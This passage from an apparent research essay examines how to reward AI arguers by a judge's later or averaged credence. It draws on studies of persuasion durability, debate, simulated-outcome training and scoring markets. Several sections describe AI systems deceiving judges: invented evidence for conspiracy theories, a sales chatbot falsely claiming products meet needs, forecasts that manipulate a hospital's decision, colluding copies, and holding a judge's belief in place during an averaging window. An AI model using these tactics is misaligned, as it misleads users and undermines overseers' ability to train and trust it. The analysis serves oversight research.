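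Two studies with shorter follow-ups found that the effects of persuasion were still present after two weeks, though neither measured a belief that could be true or false. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a conversation with an AI made the 400 participants more willing to admit that they might be wrong, and the effect was just as large after 14 days. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 47 of 53 participants returned after 14 to 16 days, and the changes in their moral views were still present.

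### Why nobody has settled the question

Both political studies checked the accuracy of what AI said. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues fact-checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. In the 2026 study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people barely noticed the difference. The correlation was only 0.05 between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. These results describe the effect straight after the conversation, so they don't show whether people who heard more false claims changed their minds back sooner.

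The debunking studies can't show how long people stay persuaded of a falsehood, because their AI argued only for the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did persuade people of falsehoods, but corrected them as soon as they had rated their beliefs, so any later survey would have measured the effect of that correction. Most researchers would consider it wrong to delay the correction and leave people believing a conspiracy theory for two months.

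A better experiment would use harmless claims, such as obscure ones about astronomy. Researchers would persuade some people of true claims and others of false ones, match the two groups on how far their beliefs moved at first, and wait a month before revealing which claims were true. Published studies of AI persuasion don't seem to include this comparison. Older psychology research on how people respond to corrections may come closer.

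Even a clear result from that experiment would describe the average argument, while training favors the arguments that earn the most reward. Suppose nine out of ten misleading arguments keep 10% of their effect after a month, and the tenth keeps 90%. The average is 18%, but an AI rewarded for what the judge believes after a month will learn to use the tenth. The used-car seller's forged service book and wound-back odometer are arguments of this lasting kind.

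### Correcting a false belief

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' corrections worked far better than any of the delays. After the AI had argued for a conspiracy theory, participants learned in a second conversation that it had misled them and why each of its false claims was wrong. In the first experiment, belief in the theory then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the AI argued for it. One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. GPT-4o raised this to 99% with invented evidence, and the correction lowered it to 10%.

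In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues also measured belief after a correction in the groups where the AI had argued against the theory, and the effect of those arguments survived. A correction therefore removes false persuasion and leaves true persuasion in place, which equal fading can't do. If an AI earned a point for each point that belief moved towards its side, it would have earned 13.6 for the false argument in the first experiment before the correction and −5.8 after it.

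An overseer can't always arrange such a correction. The second conversation began by admitting the deception and worked from a list of claims known to be false, which an overseer with no answer key doesn't have. Correcting individual claims may not be enough either, because a judge who later checks every fact and finds it true may still keep the false conclusion. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, its arguments for a conspiracy theory still raised belief by 4.6 points, because the AI could select suggestive facts and leave out their context.

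Judges may also become worse at checking for themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), researchers followed people through four weeks of sessions in which a chatbot helped them tell true information from false. The chatbot corrected their mistakes during the sessions, but when they judged new items alone immediately afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower in the fourth week than at the start. Dependence on the chatbot or tiredness might explain the decline.

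### Judges who changed their minds in both directions

Overall accuracy doesn't show how many judges an AI talked out of the right answer. Two studies of debate counted changes both to and from the right answer.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 68 people with strong views on COVID-19, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus and half of whom were sceptical of it. These judges assessed 121 factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o either argued both sides or acted as a lone consultant that was wrong about half the time. Judges could ask questions during the three rounds, and they gave an answer and a confidence rating before the first round and after the last.

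In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the judges knew little about their topics, which included supersonic aircraft and "mirror" molecules, which are mirror images of those found in living things. Claude Opus 4.5 argued in speeches of up to 100 words. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges started with a false general belief, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Under consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

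The table shows answer changes as a percentage of all judgments. The COVID-19 figures are calculated from the accuracies and rates of answer change that Rahman and colleagues report.

| Judges | Protocol | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar science | Consultancy | 22.5% | 20.0% |
| Unfamiliar science | Debate | 4.3% | 20.7% |
| COVID-19, mainstream views | Consultancy | 22.9% | 15.4% |
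| COVID-19, mainstream views | Debate | 8.6% | 15.5% |
| COVID-19, sceptical views | Consultancy | 14.9% | 19.9% |
| COVID-19, sceptical views | Debate | 10.6% | 17.6% |

Debate corrected about as many mistakes as consultancy did. It did better almost entirely because far fewer judges abandoned a right answer when an opponent was there to defend it. The difference was small among COVID-19 sceptics, and Rahman and colleagues could not distinguish it from chance.

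In the COVID-19 consultancies, judges were more likely to switch to a correct answer than to a wrong one. Of the judges who started out wrong, 75% switched when the consultant was right, while 51% of those who started out right switched when the consultant was wrong. Debate corrected 62% of the wrong answers that judges had given with low confidence, but only 33% of those they had given with high confidence.

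Consultancy also raised the average confidence of judges on the unfamiliar topics from 57 to 73 out of 100, although they were no more accurate. A confident judge has less reason to go back and check, so the added confidence could make a mistake last longer.

Both studies took the final answer as soon as the arguments ended. Some judges who had switched answers might have switched back the next day, whether they had switched to the right answer or the wrong one. Some judges of the unfamiliar topics got a little more time, in a three-to-ten-minute discussion among two to four participants. Their accuracy fell slightly, from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. The discussion brought in no new evidence, which may be why it corrected so little.

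### How AI judges responded to the same debates

AI judges did not benefit as reliably. The researchers gave the debates on unfamiliar science to several models, which probably knew many of the facts from their training. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% before reading a debate to 79.0% afterwards, though the drop could be due to chance. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

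Human judges and Claude Sonnet 4 started from very different levels of accuracy, so it is fairer to compare the share of right answers each abandoned and the share of wrong answers each corrected. After a debate, both abandoned 11% of their right answers, but people corrected 35% of their wrong answers, while Claude corrected only 18%. Claude started with just 28 wrong answers, though, and these may have been unusually hard to correct.

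To get more mistaken judges, the researchers instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief. This table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.

| Instructed belief | Protocol | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Consultancy | 20.5% | 3.5% |
| True | Debate | 4.0% | 6.1% |
| False | Consultancy | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| False | Debate | 11.6% | 6.6% |

Claude tended to move towards whatever a lone consultant argued. With two debaters, it tended to side with the one who agreed with its instructions, so debate made the mistaken judges slightly worse. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro was instructed to hold the false belief, debate raised its accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%. An instructed belief is an imperfect substitute for a real one, because the model may be following its instructions instead of weighing the arguments. Rahman and colleagues got better results by giving AI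 judges detailed human personas. These judges reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for AI judges without personas.

### What waiting means for an AI judge

A person's belief can change between two readings because people forget, reflect and come across other information. But a language model's answer depends on its weights (the numbers set by training) and its context (the text it receives). If both stay the same, the model will give the same credence a week later, apart from randomness in how it generates answers, so the overseer has to change one of them for a later reading to differ.

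The overseer could add new evidence, clear the judge's context, or start a fresh copy of the judge. The next table applies each option to the honest and misleading arguments from the start of this section. It assumes that the new evidence lowers the judge's credence to 0.3 after the misleading argument and raises it to 0.75 after the honest one.

| Before the second reading | Misleading argument earns | Honest argument earns |
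|---|---|---|
| A week passes | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| The overseer clears the context | 0 | 0 |
| A fresh copy reads the same transcript | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| The judge receives new evidence | −0.2 | 0.25 |

Clearing the context removes the argument, so the judge's credence returns to 0.5 whichever argument the AI made. This is the extreme case of equal fading. The result is different if the judge keeps notes. If it wrote "the proof is correct" before the overseer cleared its context, it still has the conclusion but no reasoning to recheck.

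A fresh copy of the judge has the same weights, so the same transcript will probably mislead it in the same way. The copy is more useful if the overseer shows it something different, such as the evidence without the arguer's commentary. A different model may also help if it makes different mistakes.

In an experiment reported in *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), researchers tried to change AI agents' stance on a controversial claim, put the agents through eight unrelated interactions, and then checked whether any change had lasted. The unrelated interactions were close to a waiting period. With GPT and Mistral models, every persuasion tactic made lasting changes more common. Evidence-based arguments and endorsements by authorities produced the most durable changes. Durability was a poor guide to whether an argument was sound, because an arguer can invent an endorsement for a false claim as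 easily as for a true one.

The Llama model's stance changed and stayed changed most often when the researchers used no persuasion tactic. Without testing that condition, they could have mistaken the model's ordinary inconsistency for lasting persuasion. An overseer who measures an AI judge's beliefs twice also needs to measure how often those beliefs change without persuasion.

### Pressure from other judges

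Giving AI judges more time to discuss a question can make their answers worse. In the study of unfamiliar science, the researchers put copies of Claude Sonnet 4 into panels after a debate. In a panel of three, they told two copies to hold one general belief and the third to hold the opposite one. The copies then exchanged arguments over three rounds.

Judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, minority judges changed their answer 54% of the time and majority judges 5%. Minority judges gave way even when they were right. When the panel didn't have to agree, those instructed to hold the true belief gave up a correct answer 26% of the time, while those instructed to hold the false belief adopted the correct answer 18% of the time. Increasing the panel to seven copies didn't make the final answers significantly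 more accurate.

Panels that mixed different models did better. In mixed panels of seven, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 11% of the time and switched to a correct one 28% of the time. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in these panels also had different personas, so it is unclear whether the mix of models or of personas made the difference.

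## Delaying the reward until the judge knows more

With a delayed reward, the AI stops arguing, the judge sees further evidence and then states a credence, and the overseer calculates the reward from that credence.

### How much of a push survives

Suppose a push moves a judge's credence by d, and the effect fades at a constant rate k. Under the signed-change rule, the reward left after a delay t is

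d·e^(−kt)

where e is about 2.718. The table applies this to the same misleading and honest arguments as before, which move the judge from 0.5 to 0.9 and from 0.5 to 0.7, and to a lasting error, whose k is zero. The rates are per day.

| Argument | No delay | 7 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading, d = 0.4, k = 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Honest, d = 0.2, k = 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
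| Lasting error, d = 0.4, k = 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The reward for the honest argument exceeds the reward for the misleading one only after ln(0.4/0.2)/(0.1 − 0.02), or 8.7 days, so an overseer who waited only a week would still reward the misleading argument more. Waiting does not reduce the reward for the lasting error, however long the delay.

Real persuasion seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly, so the formula is too simple to predict a judge's credence. But it also fits judges who stay at 0.9 until someone explains the mistake, then drop back to 0.5. If corrections arrive at a rate of k a day, the average effect across many such judges is again 0.4·e^(−kt). Doubling the correction rate therefore reduces the effect as much as doubling the delay, so an overseer who can send the judge better evidence may not need to wait long.

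### What can happen during the delay

A homeowner with a sound roof asks an AI whether it needs replacing. The AI argues that it does, and the homeowner's credence rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Later events may or may not lower it.

| During the delay | Why the credence might fall | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The homeowner forgets the argument | They remember the conclusion |
| Reflection | They realise the AI never asked how old the roof is | Nothing they know contradicts the AI |
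| An independent critic | The critic shows that the damp comes from condensation | The critic makes the same mistake as the AI |
| Observed consequences | The loft stays dry in a storm | They have already replaced the roof |
| A better-informed judge | A surveyor inspects the rafters and gives a credence instead | The surveyor relies on the AI's summary |

The first two add no outside evidence. Reflection can expose a gap in an argument, but it can't reveal a fact that the judge has no way of knowing. A critic can supply that fact, but a critic who speaks after the AI has stopped could also mislead the judge, and the AI couldn't reply.

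Consequences are harder to fake than approval. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which trains a small language model on its users' reactions, recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result. It suggests learning from actions too, because a polite user may praise a bad recommendation but won't buy the product. A returned item or a cancelled booking can later reveal a problem that the user couldn't see at first. However, following bad advice can destroy the evidence that it was bad. A homeowner who replaces a sound roof on an AI's advice will never find out that it would have lasted.

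### Simulating the consequences

The overseer may not have to wait for real consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with simulated ones to fix a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training an AI on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who rates advice on the spot has to guess how it will turn out, and the AI can earn a higher rating by making that guess too optimistic.

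In their main experiment, a chatbot advised customers in an online shop.

1. A simulated customer asked about three products. The chatbot could see a table of their features, but the customer couldn't.
2. The customer bought one product or none.
3. Another model, called the world model, simulated the outcome, such as whether the television had the resolution the customer needed.
4. An evaluator who knew the outcomes compared two such conversations and chose the better service.
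5. Training made the chatbot more likely to behave as it had in the conversations the evaluator preferred.

The world model doesn't need to read the conversation, so the chatbot can't use what it says there to make the model simulate a good outcome. The simulations may still be wrong, but the chatbot gains nothing by trying to distort them.

The chatbots were small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, the evaluator and the world model. Liang and colleagues measured how much each purchase really helped the customer. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $1,600 when the cheapest suitable product cost $1,000 scored 0.625.

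The table shows results for Llama-2-7B trained with two algorithms. PPO learns from answers generated during training, while DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons. Satisfaction ranges from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, simulated outcomes | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
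| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, simulated outcomes | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable, yet they were almost perfectly satisfied. In one example, a customer wanted an 8K television, but none of the three available was 8K. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of them were, while the one trained on simulated outcomes said that none were. The method still worked fairly well when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, although its simulations were less accurate.

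Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Participants chose what to ask from a short list, read answers the chatbots had written in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service out of 5, then rated it again after those who had bought something learned whether it met their requirements.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated outcomes |
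|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's first ratings didn't distinguish between the two chatbots, but their second ratings clearly did. Both ratings came in the same session, so the change was due to new information rather than the passage of time. That information was unusually good, because buyers learned outright whether the chatbot had misled them. An overseer asking about economic policy has no table of product features to check the answer against, and a world model that contains the AI's false beliefs would simulate outcomes that confirm them.

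The simulation also has to look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping early shrinks exponentially with the number of steps simulated. If each step brings a benefit between −1 and 1 and counts 10% less than the one before, stopping after 10 steps could misjudge the difference between two AIs by up to 6.3, out of a possible 20. Stopping after 50 steps reduces the maximum error to 0.09. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss the causes and effects in a long, multi-stage process.

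People's opinions also change when they act on real advice. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) collected users' ratings of AI answers immediately and again after they had acted on them. The two ratings often differed, and users frequently revised their views of the answers' accuracy and relevance. The study measured the later judgments but didn't train a model on them.

### Using the later credence as a yardstick

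Suppose a surveyor's report lowers the homeowner's credence that the roof needs replacing to 0.05, whatever the AI said before. Measured after the report, the signed change is −0.45 for an AI assigned to argue for replacement, whether it lied, argued carefully or said nothing. An AI that can choose its side still learns to pick the one the evidence will support. But when the evidence is this strong, the signed-change reward doesn't depend on the argument, so it can't train the AI to argue honestly.

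The overseer can avoid this by using the scoring-gain rule to judge the earlier credence, with the later credence as the reference q. If q is 0.05, the rewards in base-2 logarithms are as follows.

| Homeowner's credence straight after the argument | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | −2.163 |
| 0.6 | −0.293 |
| 0.5, unchanged | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.578 |

The AI now earns more the closer it brings the homeowner to the view they will hold after the report. However, q is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. If no surveyor comes and the homeowner is still at 0.9 a month later, q is 0.9 and the misleading argument earns 0.531.

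### Rewarding each contribution at the end

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh designed a mechanism in which the later evidence comes from additional copies of the same AI. The copies all have the same knowledge and speak in turn.

1. The first copy offers a piece of information, and the evaluator notes what they would now decide.
2. Another copy adds something, and the evaluator notes their decision again. This repeats until the next copy expects to earn less by speaking than by staying silent.
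3. Knowing everything the copies have said, the evaluator estimates how much each change of decision helped or harmed. Each copy earns this amount minus the cost of its information.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call this the marginal-value mechanism. It extends market making to decisions other than forecasts. In their loan example, the reward for the copy that reports the missed payment is now negative, while the copy that adds the context earns 0.132.

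They prove that, in equilibrium, the first copy offers the evaluator something that no later copy can profit from overturning, and the others stay silent. As with the predictor in market making, the threat of correction is enough to make a misleading argument unprofitable.

The threat can also stop a copy from making a true argument. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an abstract example, which might apply to a doctor choosing between an old drug and a new one. The doctor starts out favouring the old drug, but the new one is better, and choosing it is worth 1. If one copy cites a trial that supports the new drug, another can easily object that many patients dropped out, and only a reanalysis costing 100 would show that this didn't affect the result. No copy will spend 100 to earn 1, so the objection would stand and the first copy would lose reward. It therefore doesn't mention the trial,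 and the doctor prescribes the worse drug.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh admit that the mechanism falls short of their goal here. They hope to show that the harm can't exceed some measure of the effort needed to defend the correct information, but they haven't proved this. A manipulative claim could also survive if refuting it takes more effort than the reward justifies.

The copies might also collude. If they shared their total reward, they would do best to stop after the missed payment, just as a lone seller scored on the buyer's last estimate would. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore set no limit on the number of copies, so that another can always join and expose the omission. But it isn't obvious that a copy of the same model would break an agreement to collude.

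### Scoring forecasters against the last one

In the self-resolving markets Srinivasan proposed, earlier forecasters are scored against the last forecaster's probability, which they can influence through their own reports. They score best when the last forecaster agrees with them and is certain. If both report 0.9, the earlier forecaster scores −0.469 in base-2 logarithms, compared with −0.971 if both report 0.6. An exaggerated report can therefore raise the earlier forecaster's score if it makes the last forecaster more confident.

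Srinivasan's remedy is to put enough independent information between an earlier forecaster and the last one that the earlier one's exaggeration has little effect on the last forecast. The forecasters nearest the end have too few people after them, so they receive a flat fee instead of a score. Suppose each forecaster has a private clue that points the right way 70% of the time. By Srinivasan's formula, 45 new clues in between are enough to guarantee that an earlier forecaster can't expect to shift the last one's probability by more than 0.01. If the clues are right 90% of the time, 11 are enough.

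An overseer could therefore measure the delay by the number of independent pieces of evidence that have reached the judge since the AI stopped arguing, which is more useful than counting days. But the calculation assumes that the clues are independent once the truth is fixed, and that the forecasters update by the rules of probability. If the AI has taught a judge to distrust all surveyors, the judge will interpret the next 45 survey reports differently.

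A second design runs two separate markets on the same question and scores the forecasters in one against a forecaster in the other. Forecasters then can't mislead the person they are scored against. They still have some incentive to move their forecasts towards what everyone believed at the start, but this incentive also shrinks as the other market gathers more information. However, each market has only half the information. For a belief-change reward, the equivalent would be a second judge who sees the later evidence but never hears the AI.

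Srinivasan leaves testing the mechanism on people to future work. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such schemes, describes it as a sequence of forecasters scored against one another, not a conventional market. According to the review, an ordinary market probably couldn't be settled at its own final price, because that price would be a bubble with no underlying value. Researchers once settled a market about scientific replications this way when the replications took far longer than expected. That doesn't show that the idea works, because the traders had expected real results to decide their payouts.

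### Markets that settle on evidence

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes markets that settle bets using the evidence traders submit instead of anyone's final belief. The main example is a market on which of several language models is best at a task. Traders bet on the answer and can also submit test questions with correct answers. Once the market has collected a set number of questions, it calculates the share that each model gets right and draws the winner at random, giving better odds to models with higher scores.

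A trader who has bet on one model might hide the questions it gets wrong. Hossain and colleagues limit the gain from this with a setting called the temperature, which controls how strongly the scores affect the draw. Suppose the market collects 1,000 questions, model A gets 70% right and model B gets 60%, and one trader has 20 of them.

| Temperature | Chance that model A wins | Most the trader can shift that chance by hiding questions |
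|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% | 10 percentage points |
| 1 | 52.5% | 1 percentage point |

The setting that protects the market from this trader also makes the outcome close to a coin toss. Hossain and colleagues reply that whoever created the market can ignore the outcome and read the scores directly, as long as traders have submitted all their evidence. To encourage this, the market pays for good evidence even from traders who don't bet, and pays most when the current odds are most uncertain.

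These guarantees cover hidden evidence but not fabricated evidence, which could change both the settlement and the trader's pay. An AI judge therefore screens each submission. A trader who disagrees with a decision can challenge it by staking money and writing a counter-argument, and loses the stake if the judge doesn't change its decision. Hossain and colleagues considered having other traders screen submissions, but those traders would have their own bets to protect. They acknowledge that the whole market still depends on the AI judge.

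For markets that settle on a real event, Hossain and colleagues propose measuring the quality of evidence by how far it moves the AI judge's belief, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is itself a belief-change reward, and it has the familiar flaw that moving the judge's belief away and back adds to the total. Evidence that moves the judge from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.531, and evidence that moves it back adds 0.737. Together they add 1.268, more than the 1 added by a document that takes the judge straight from 0.5 to certainty. Hossain and colleagues expect a competent judge to ignore false evidence, but an overseer worried about manipulation can't assume this.

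### Slower training and harder credit assignment

If an AI needs 500 rounds of training and each round must wait a week for the judge's later credence, training takes almost ten years. The overseer can overlap the rounds, but then the rewards that arrive each week are for the behaviour of an older version of the AI.

*Position* (2026) argues for training language models to improve their users' well-being, but notes that developers rarely measure long-term outcomes and find it hard to turn them into frequent training signals. *GenRec* (2026) describes a recommendation system at Netflix, where measures of members' long-term satisfaction are noisy and arrive late. The developers therefore use historical data to estimate which short-term behaviour is associated with long-term satisfaction, and give that behaviour more weight in training.

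An overseer could train a model to predict the judge's later credence and use its prediction as an immediate reward. But the AI might then learn to fool the predictor instead of the judge. The overseer would need to keep measuring the judge's actual later credence in some cases to notice when the predictions became inaccurate.

A delay also makes it harder to tell which argument deserves the reward, a difficulty known as credit assignment. Suppose a judge gives a true claim a probability of 0.5, hears the AI argue for it, and gives it 0.85 a month later. A similar judge who saw the same news but never heard the AI reaches 0.8. If the reward is the signed change in the judge's belief, the AI receives 0.35, although it contributed only 0.05.

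Using a comparison judge removes the effect of the news on average, but individual judges still vary. If their credences after a month have a standard deviation of 0.2, the overseer needs about 250 judges in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05. With a standard deviation of 0.05, 16 in each group would be enough. AI judges make such comparisons much easier, because the overseer can give copies of one model identical evidence and vary only whether they hear the argument.

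### Influencing the later evidence

A delay also gives the AI a reason to influence whoever supplies the later evidence. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a related problem with AIs rewarded for accurate forecasts. A hospital has to decide whether to give extra care to patients who have a 90% chance of dying without it and a 20% chance with it. It asks an AI to predict both figures. If the AI answers honestly, the hospital gives the care, and the AI's forecast of 20% gets an expected log score of −0.722. If the AI falsely predicts that extra care would raise the risk above 90%, the hospital withholds it. The AI's accurate forecast of 90% without care then gets an expected score of −0.469, which is better because deaths are easier to predict at 90% than at 20%.

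Hudson's solution is to use at least two AIs and reward each with its own score minus the average score of the others. Making the outcome more predictable then raises all their scores equally, so it doesn't change any AI's reward. Hudson proves that honest forecasts are an equilibrium if all the AIs know the true probabilities, and that the hospital can then choose the best action. In a toy environment, this kind of training also removed manipulation an AI had already learned, faster and more thoroughly than just taking away the incentive to manipulate.

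An AI scored against a judge's later belief could gain in similar ways. It could urge the homeowner to replace the roof at once, so that no contrary evidence arrives, or recommend a surveyor who always finds something wrong. Competition between two AIs might not prevent this. In Hudson's model, the AIs can influence the hospital's decision but not its results. A surveyor's opinion is easier to influence, and an AI that shifts that opinion towards its own forecast raises its own score and lowers its rival's. The overseer can reduce the danger by choosing the surveyor before the AI speaks and not letting the surveyor read the conversation.

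### Judges who update too slowly

Even a judge who has seen through an argument might not admit it. *Epistemic incentives and sluggish updating* (Christiano, 2018) considers people whose reputation depends on how well their earlier beliefs match their later ones. Judging people this way can be more reliable than comparing one forecast with one outcome, since luck affects the outcome. But it gives them a reason to report changes of mind gradually, which Christiano calls sluggish updating.

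For example, a forecaster says in January that there is a 75% chance of a recession, but by February believes the chance is 50%. Announcing the change makes the January forecast look bad immediately. If the forecaster sticks to 75%, there is still an even chance that a recession will come and make them look right. People may respond to this incentive without planning to deceive anyone.

The same could happen to a judge if the overseer checks that their credences are consistent, or prefers judges whose views stay steady. Suppose a misleading argument raises the judge from 0.5 to 0.9, and later evidence convinces them that 0.3 is right, but they report 0.6 to avoid looking foolish. Under the signed-change rule, the AI earns 0.1 when it should have earned −0.2. Using the later credence as a yardstick doesn't solve this, because q is too high as well. The rate k in the fading formula also looks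 lower than it is, so the overseer may mistake a temporary effect for a lasting one.

Christiano's remedies include not treating changes of belief as direct evidence of poor judgment, and explicitly predicting how other people's beliefs will change. Such predictions can reveal when a judge is updating too slowly. If the judge's credence falls from 0.9 to 0.6, then to 0.45 and then to 0.38, with no new evidence after the first fall, anyone watching could have predicted the later falls. The overseer can also ask a new judge for the later credence, since a new judge has no earlier answer to defend.

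## Averaging or randomising when the judge's belief is read

Delaying a reading gives time for a push to fade. An overseer can also record the judge's credence many times and base the reward on the average, so that a push affects the reward only through the share of readings it changes.

### How an average shrinks a late push

Suppose the overseer takes n readings and replaces the final credence with their average:

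(p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n)/n

A push that raises m of the n readings by d raises their average by d × m/n. If the overseer takes a reading after each of ten turns, and the AI raises the judge's credence by 0.3 on the last turn, the average rises by 0.3 × 1/10, or 0.03, while a single final reading would have risen by 0.3. Polymarket's 60-second average works the same way.

An average does worse against an early push that fades. Suppose the AI makes the push at the start of the ten turns, and half of the remaining effect disappears every five turns. A quarter is left at the end, so a single reading ten turns after the push is only 0.075 higher. The average also includes the period when the push was fresh. If the overseer records the credence continuously, the average rises by

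0.3 × (1/10) × ∫₀¹⁰ 2^(−t/5) dt ≈ 0.16

which is more than twice as much. The table shows how much of a 0.3 increase counts towards the reward. The fading pushes lose half their effect every five turns.

| Argument | One reading at the end | Average over ten turns | One reading ten turns after the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push on the last turn, fades | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.075 |
| Push at the start, fades | 0.075 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
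| Push at the start, never fades | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| True argument on the last turn, never fades | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

Averaging therefore guards against late pushes, and delay guards against fading ones. Neither reduces the reward for a lasting error made at the start.

Combining averaging with a waiting period doesn't always improve on waiting alone. Suppose the AI stops talking after ten turns, and the overseer averages the judge's credence over the next ten turns instead of reading it once at the end of them. A push on the AI's last turn then leaves an effect of 0.16 in the result instead of 0.075. The AI can't make a late push during the wait, so averaging only adds earlier readings, when the effect of the last push had faded less.

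Averaging can still reduce random errors in the judge's reports. If each report has an error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average of ten has an error of about 0.016, provided the errors are independent. They may not be, because a judge who remembers the last answer may repeat it. An AI that keeps talking to the judge during the wait, as a personal assistant would, can push the judge's belief near the end of it. In that case, the overseer needs both a long delay and an average of the reports from the final part of the wait.

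### What honest arguments lose

Averaging reduces the reward for true arguments made late. In the last row of the table, a true argument made on the last turn earns a tenth of what it would have earned on the first. This gives an AI a reason to present its best evidence early, which is often useful. But some true arguments have to come late, because they reply to another argument or point out a flaw that took time to find.

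Suppose a proposer opens a debate with a misleading argument that raises the judge's credence from 0.5 to 0.9, and the critic later finds the flaw and lowers the credence to 0.3. If the first seven readings are 0.9 and the last three are 0.3, averaging gives the proposer 0.72. The final-verdict rule would give it 0.3, less than the 0.5 it could have had by saying nothing. Averaging therefore rewards a misleading argument that the final-verdict rule would penalise. The average falls below 0.5 only if the critic's reply arrives in time for the fourth reading, which brings it down to 0.48.

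Averaging does help when the debaters keep reversing each other's effect on the judge's credence. If the credence is 0.9 after each of the proposer's speeches and 0.3 after each of the critic's, the final reading depends on who speaks last, but the average over ten speeches is 0.6 either way. An overseer could get this benefit with fewer drawbacks by starting the averaging window only after the critic has had time to examine the main argument, and by including the same number of speeches from each side.

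### Where the weight goes

The overseer also has to decide how much each reading counts. Suppose the overseer takes a reading after every message from a lone consultant. The consultant raises the judge's credence to 0.9 and then sends nine short messages that add nothing. The judge then looks up the facts, the credence falls to 0.3, and the overseer takes one more reading. The average of the eleven readings is 0.85, mostly because of the filler. Weighting each reading by the time it represents would remove the reward for sending more messages, but not the reward for delaying the correction.

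Designers of financial benchmarks, published reference prices used to settle contracts, face the same problem. If every trade counted equally, a manipulator could split one large order into a hundred small ones and get a hundred times the influence. A volume-weighted average price counts each trade in proportion to its size, so splitting gains nothing. *Robust benchmark design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2021) provides a theoretical basis for this widely used average. An earlier version of the paper shows that volume weighting gives the best unbiased weighted average when the administrator can't detect or deter splitting.

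Manipulators are likely to push wherever the formula gives them the most influence. The VIX, an index of how much investors expect US share prices to fluctuate, has a settlement value calculated from the prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. Griffin and Shams (2018), in *Manipulation in the VIX?*, found that trading jumped at settlement time only in the options used in the calculation, and jumped more in those with greater influence on it. They tested several innocent explanations, including hedging, and concluded that manipulation fitted the evidence better. According to BloombergQuint's *Is the VIX Being Gamed?*, the exchange operator Cboe disagrees and attributes the jumps to traders replacing VIX futures with options. If an overseer gave the judge's last reading double weight, an AI would have a similar reason to concentrate on influencing that reading.

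### Pushing early and holding the judge there

If the reward depends on the judge's average belief over a window, an AI can adapt by shifting that belief at the start of the window and then keeping the judge from recovering. It could repeat its claim each turn, or change the subject whenever the judge gets close to noticing the flaw.

India's securities regulator, SEBI, has accused the US trading firm Jane Street of manipulating a thirty-minute average in a similar way. Options on the Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares, settled on the volume-weighted average of share prices between 3:00 and 3:30 pm. SEBI's *Interim Order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street Group*, issued in July 2025, alleges that on 10 July 2024 the firm began selling heavily at 2:30 pm, before the window opened, and continued almost until the close. It sold about 28 billion rupees of bank shares and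 related futures. By the close, it held options equivalent to a bet of 442 billion rupees on a fall in the index. SEBI says that the firm made 5.6 billion rupees from options on the three days when it traded this way.

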